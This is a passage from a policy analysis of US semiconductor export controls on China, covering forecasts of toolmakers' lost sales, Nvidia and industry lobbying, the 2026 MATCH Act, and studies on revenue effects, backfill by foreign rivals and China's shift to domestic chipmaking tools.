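| All | 100% | $11.2 billion |
| 45 nanometres and below | 73% | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nanometres and below | 56% | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nanometres and below | 8% | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nanometres and below | 0% | minimal |

The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors near 16 nanometres. Khan's figures imply that a control at that level would lose toolmakers in three countries a combined $1 billion or so in sales a year, whereas Applied, Lam and KLA alone warned investors of up to $5.9 billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the rules also covered memory fabs and China was buying more equipment by 2022. Still, Khan's table shows why two controls can differ tenfold in cost even when the companies affected have the same China revenue share.

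To address the research problem, Khan proposed that governments fund research at the affected companies, up to the amount of their lost gross margin. This would leave the companies about as well off as before.

### From forecasts to lobbying

The Chamber reprinted the Boston study's figures, Khan cited them, and ITIF uses one of them, the $12 billion fall in research spending, to corroborate its own result. The four documents contain only two models, one of them commissioned by the industry's lobby, though a reader could mistake them for four separate sources.

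The industry has not opposed every control. Khan notes that the Semiconductor Industry Association suggested in November 2020 that chip-producing countries coordinate their export controls, much as Khan proposed. Khan also warns that licensing delays can drive customers away, citing a 2019 submission by Lam Research to a government review of export controls. Both positions reflect the worry that foreign companies will take any sale that only Americans are forbidden to make.

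In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep the Gain AI Act, another measure on AI chip exports, out of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists against his bill. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia took in $5 million from Chinese customers every hour and a half, so even a small chance of keeping those sales would justify spending that much.

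Banks made the accusation on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, treated Nvidia's China revenue as a motive and accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

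### The MATCH Act

The main fight in 2026 over toolmakers' sales is about the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Members introduced it on 2 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors.

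The bill's first version would have banned sales of two kinds of machine anywhere in China, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Immersion lithography machines, a speciality of ASML, print circuit patterns through a layer of water. Cryogenic etching tools, made by Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron, carve wafers at very low temperatures. The bill also covered every fab run by five Chinese companies: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself and extend US jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment, according to Manufacturing Dive.

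Equipment suppliers objected, and the sponsors narrowed the bill before the committee vote. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the new version dropped the China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools. It still barred foreign companies from supplying CXMT, YMTC and SMIC plants that could not buy American tools. The ban on immersion lithography also stayed, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

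Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls the etching concession somewhat cosmetic, since existing rules already kept Chinese chipmakers from getting those tools. The concession may still help Lam, because the Commerce Department can relax its own rules, but only Congress could relax a ban written into law.

That permanence is part of the bill's appeal to supporters, who don't want limits on China to depend on each administration's priorities. They also argue that the present rules have loopholes and are unfair to American companies. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that Chinese companies can buy from foreign suppliers under looser rules, or install equipment in older plants that the controls don't cover directly. American toolmakers then lose the sale, and China still gets the machine. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET endorsed the bill on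 these grounds in a release from the Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, calling it prudent to work with allies before imposing controls on foreign products. Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor, said the bill "levels the competitive landscape".

Supporters cite the industry's own warning about foreign rivals as a reason to restrict those rivals. Some American companies would benefit directly, including Micron, the largest US memory maker, whose competitors CXMT and YMTC would find it harder to expand.

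Opponents can point first to the $19 billion that Applied, Lam and KLA took in from China in 2025, a figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The ban on immersion lithography could hurt all three companies even though none of them makes the machines, because a fab without the right lithography has no use for the other tools on the line. Fabs at 28 nanometres and below need immersion machines or more advanced ones, and Khan expected those fabs to account for 56% of China's fab-tool spending in 2021. If that proportion still held, about $11 billion of the three companies' China revenue would be exposed. The early losses would be much smaller, since Chinese fabs already own many immersion machines and would still need American tools to use with them.

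ASML, Europe's largest chip-equipment maker, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The bill would also restrict ASML's sales to China and its servicing of machines already installed there.

Another objection is that pressure on allies may backfire. Khan considered US controls on foreign-made goods effective but preferred agreement with allies, and warned that overusing the controls could lead foreign companies to remove American parts from their products. European satellite makers did this after the United States imposed broad controls on space technology. If that happened again, American toolmakers could lose customers outside China too, and China's share of their revenue would not measure that loss. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing had also denounced the bill and two related measures as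 a threat to global supply chains.

By then lawmakers were trying to attach all three measures to the annual defence bill (the NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued in November that Congress should leave such provisions out to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

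The Blackwell ban would not reduce Nvidia's current China revenue, because the government has not allowed Blackwell sales there. It would rule out licences while it was in force. The possibility of getting those licences might be worth a great deal to Nvidia, but it does not appear in the company's accounts.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Faisal also says that the negotiators had softened the MATCH Act again, replacing an earlier draft's outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that ASML and others get US permission. As of 4 December Congress had not published the text of the defence bill, so the final scope of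 the lithography ban was uncertain.

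## What studies found after the controls took effect

The forecasts cited in Congress assume that an American company can't replace the Chinese customers it loses. Four economists tested this assumption with company data in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which followed American suppliers after the Commerce Department put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper, which first circulated as "Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling" and was revised in February 2025.

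The study covers the listing of individual Chinese companies in all industries, and its accounting data end in 2022. The October 2022 rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools therefore barely affect its results.

### Suppliers whose customers went on a list

The economists took 732 Chinese organisations from three US government lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users, and a list of buyers whose legitimacy officials could not confirm. They matched the names to a commercial database of customers and suppliers. They counted an American company as an affected supplier if it was selling to one of these organisations around the time the government listed it. The study has share prices for 156 affected suppliers and financial accounts for 126.

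The comparison group consists of similarly sized American companies in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed customer. The economists compared the two groups from three years before each listing to three years after. A tariff or slump that hit the whole industry should affect both groups, so it should not explain a difference between them.

| Measure | Change at affected suppliers, relative to the comparison group |
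|---|---|
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | no significant change |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | up 50 to 75% |
| New Chinese customers | down 60 to 68% |
| Number of US customers | no significant change |

These are relative changes, so an affected supplier's revenue may still have grown, only more slowly than its peers' revenue. The suppliers also pulled back from unlisted Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these customers would pass goods on to listed companies or be listed themselves. A listing can therefore cost suppliers revenue well beyond the sales it forbids. The suppliers did not make up the difference elsewhere. Over three years, they gained no significant number of customers in the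 United States, and the share of their customers in Europe and the rest of Asia did not rise.

Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers on average, so an 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large. Listed companies such as Huawei probably bought far more than a typical customer. But the estimate may also include some other weakness among Huawei's suppliers that their industry and size don't explain. The economists also dropped 17 of 156 cases, those in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. That choice tilts the sample towards suppliers that suffered, although they report similar but noisier results with all the cases included.

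The share-price result is an average over 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, but later writers have sometimes stretched these findings. In CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi present them as the effect of the 7 October 2022 announcement. Direct evidence on the newer rules is scarce. Even *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a recent US Census Bureau working paper on what controls cost American exporters, tests the 2014 restrictions on Russia.

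### What the fall in share prices measures

In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than expected from their usual relationship to the wider market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which across 156 suppliers gives the study's best-known figure, a total loss of $130 billion. An $857 million loss from a 2.5% fall implies an average company worth about $34 billion, so the largest companies probably account for much of the total.

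A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in all future years, so the $130 billion is not a year's lost sales and can't be compared with ITIF's forecast of $77 billion a year. If a company would have kept 25 cents of profit from each dollar of lost sales, an $857 million fall in its value would correspond to about $3.4 billion of lost sales. Ignoring interest, that could mean $1.7 billion a year for two years or $340 million a year for ten.

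Besides the banned sales, investors may also be reacting to the possibility of more controls or Chinese retaliation. In May 2023 China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, although no US rule had forbidden those sales.

Investors' trading can deepen the fall in share prices. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025) found that actively managed funds immediately sold affected suppliers' shares, and also sold shares in other companies that exported to China. The abnormal fall in this sample was 3.6%. The paper's September 2026 revision adds that the share prices later recovered.

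The economists offer two explanations. The funds may have finished selling, in which case the initial fall in share prices exaggerated the damage. Or investors may have wanted a higher return for holding riskier shares, which lowers the price at first and raises returns afterwards. Under either explanation, share prices can recover without any new sales, so the recovery doesn't show that the lost customers came back.

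Gupta, Borges and Leonard Palazzi give a cruder measure for the October 2022 rules. They report that an index of 30 large chip companies fell 8% after the announcement and later recovered. The 8% figure includes the effects of anything else that moved the stock market in those days.

### Whether other customers replace the lost sales

For chipmaking tools, Gregory Allen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the New York Fed study. He argues in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the controls moved demand for advanced tools out of China but probably did not shrink total demand. Like Khan, he reasons that someone else will build the fabs that China can't equip. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and has no separate China element in its models. Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive,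 has also said that customers who decide against investing in China will invest elsewhere.

Both findings can be true, because a supplier of parts for Huawei's phones may have no other customer for them, while a few toolmakers supply nearly every advanced fab in the world. But Allen relies mostly on this reasoning and on statements by executives who were reassuring investors, and does not estimate what demand would have been without the controls.

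Toolmakers replaced some of their lost sales with sales to other Chinese companies. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published findings based on sales data from the five largest toolmakers (Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron). Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by $0.9 billion, while its sales to companies that the government listed later, by February 2025, rose by nearly $3 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was standing in for the first, though it does not accuse Lam of breaking the law. Shifts like this help explain why toolmakers' Chinese revenue barely showed the losses they had predicted in late 2022.

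Whether AI chips work the same way is disputed. When factories can't make enough of them, Nvidia can use the capacity freed by making fewer chips for China to make chips for other buyers. Colette Kress relied on this argument when she pointed to Nvidia's backlog of orders. Marco Macchiavelli, one of the New York Fed study's four economists, argues in *Back & Forth 5*, a published debate, that companies lose revenue because they can't easily find customers outside China. But that finding comes from years before the AI boom, and probably few of the suppliers studied had a backlog like Nvidia's.

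Nvidia's resale of H20 chips outside China made up for only about a twelfth of the sales it estimated it had lost that quarter. The chips were already in stock when the US imposed the licence requirement. With a year's notice, Nvidia could have ordered different chips from its manufacturer and might have lost much less.

A company can also keep its sales while the United States loses the production. Allen found that the three American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that companies had originally moved shipments abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. China's share of revenue doesn't show this lost production, because a machine adds the same amount to revenue whether it is built in Malaysia or California.

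### Research spending since the controls

Forecasters predicted that lower sales would mean less research. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, looks for this effect in the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. It uses what managers told investors to determine which companies the controls had affected, then compares each company's research spending in the two years before a control with the two years after.

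| Control | Research growth, affected companies | Research growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| October 2022 rules | 68% | 27% |

The AI boom makes the 2022 result hard to interpret, even though it looks like the stronger evidence. The companies these rules affected were often those with the most to gain from AI, so their research spending could rise by 68% and still be lower than it would have been without the controls. Schumacher acknowledges this problem and notes that governments were also offering chip companies large subsidies at the time. The choice of companies may also inflate the result, because they were the members of the index in September 2024, after some companies had already benefited from the boom more than others.

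The Huawei comparison is less dramatic and probably more informative, since it mostly predates the boom. After Huawei's listing, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. The New York Fed study found that affected suppliers cut staff but kept up capital spending, though it didn't measure research. Both results count against the assumption in ITIF's model that research falls in proportion to revenue.

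Other CSIS authors consider the danger more serious. Gupta, Borges and Leonard Palazzi describe a worst-case "death spiral", in which lost sales lead to less research, weaker products and further lost sales. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell warn in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* that losing market share in China could undermine American companies over time. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they add that American and allied companies have already lost substantial revenue.

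They give no total for that loss, and the three American toolmakers earned more revenue from China in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022. The evidence against their longer-term warning is weaker, because two years of high research spending during a boom can't show what these companies would cut in a slump, when replacement demand is weak and profits are low.

### Sales by foreign rivals

The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in their 2024 fiscal years, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of their combined revenue. The committee cites this share to show how much China depends on foreign tools, while industry groups cite similar shares to show what controls could cost.

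Its data also give the most direct measure of backfill, meaning sales that foreign rivals make because American companies can't. In the table, a restricted buyer is a Chinese company that was on a US military, investment or export list at the time of the sale.

| Toolmaker | Sales to restricted buyers, 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, Lam and KLA together | $0.79 billion | down 56% |
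| ASML | $2.98 billion | more than tripled, with Tokyo Electron |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | more than tripled, with ASML |

The American companies' sales to restricted buyers fell by about $1.0 billion, while sales to those buyers by the two foreign companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, rose by at least $2.8 billion. Much of that increase can't have replaced lost American sales, because ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which the American companies don't make. Some of it came from existing customers that became restricted as the US government added companies to its lists. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three American companies, but even if all its restricted sales in 2024 had replaced American ones, they would equal only 6% of the three companies' China revenue that fiscal year.

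Backfill may have mattered more after December 2024, when the government listed many more fabs. In 2024, two of the American toolmakers, which the committee doesn't name, earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from companies that were on a list by February 2025, but only 2% from companies already listed at the time of the sale. If all the newly restricted sales had stopped, these two toolmakers would have lost close to half their Chinese revenue. Yet the three American toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by only about 9% in fiscal 2025, even though most of that fiscal year came after the new listings.

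Listing a customer often doesn't end sales to it. Some of the lists restrict investment, not exports, and the Commerce Department grants licences. Between 2021 and 2024 it approved 149 of the 262 applications that two toolmakers made to supply the chipmaker SMIC or its affiliates, under a permissive policy written for SMIC. Counting all revenue from listed customers as lost would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

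The New York Fed study also found backfill across industries. Foreign companies that already supplied a listed Chinese customer saw their revenue rise after the listing, especially if they were based in countries allied with the United States. In the debate with Macchiavelli, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that controls reduce American companies' sales, but they worry more about foreign rivals helping China reach the technical frontier. They conclude that allies should join the controls. The MATCH Act takes the same approach, but it would not return any sales to American companies.

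### Chinese tools in Chinese fabs

Design-out, in which Chinese buyers replace American products, could outlast any particular rule. Allen puts Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases in China at 9.6% in 2023 and quotes a 15% estimate from the research firm Bernstein. Later figures are much higher. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports data from China's chip industry association for 2024 and 2025.

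| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share at home | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | House Select Committee |
| 2021 | below 8% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |
| 2023 | 9.6% to 15% | Allen |
| 2024 | 25% | TrendForce |
| 2025 | 35% | TrendForce |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 may be partly due to a change of source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* describes the 35% as a share of equipment in use, but a share of purchases seems more plausible. Even if half of all new tools in 2025 had been Chinese, new tools would have had to make up 40% of all machines in China's fabs to raise the share in use by ten points in a year.

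Financial News (2026) reports the same 35% share for domestically sourced equipment, citing Deloitte China, in a market worth $55.9 billion. Foreign companies therefore still sold about $36 billion of equipment, and a ten-point loss of market share cost them about $5.6 billion in a year. American companies bore only part of that loss. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. These are the main businesses of Applied and Lam, so both companies are more exposed than the average suggests.

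More losses are likely. Van Gerven cites reports that Beijing now approves fab expansions only if chipmakers buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unofficial, but Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed half.

Allen thinks Chinese policy would have caused much of this even without the controls. A 2015 official roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for some older processes by 2020, and the state was funding toolmakers well before the broad controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without any American controls. The October 2022 rules slowed Chinese toolmakers in one respect, by cutting them off from American parts and experts.

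Macchiavelli argues that controls push China to replace American technology sooner, and CSET also expects them to drive Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. Allen gives some of the best evidence for this view. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology, although no significant US control yet applied to YMTC. They had seen Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips in 2018. Allen also thought in 2024 that Chinese demand for domestic tools was already close to its limit, but later figures make that doubtful.

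The New York Fed study comes closest to separating the effect of US controls from that of China's push for domestic buying. After the US listed them, Chinese companies formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted Chinese companies did, though both groups operated under the same national policy. The controls therefore probably sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers, at least for listed companies. But Washington tends to list the national champions that Beijing pushes hardest to buy domestically, so that pressure may account for some of the difference.

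Sales that Lam would have lost by 2025 anyway because of Chinese policy are not a cost of the controls. But if the controls made Chinese customers switch suppliers sooner, that cost includes sales of legacy tools that Washington never banned, and lifting the controls may not bring those customers back.
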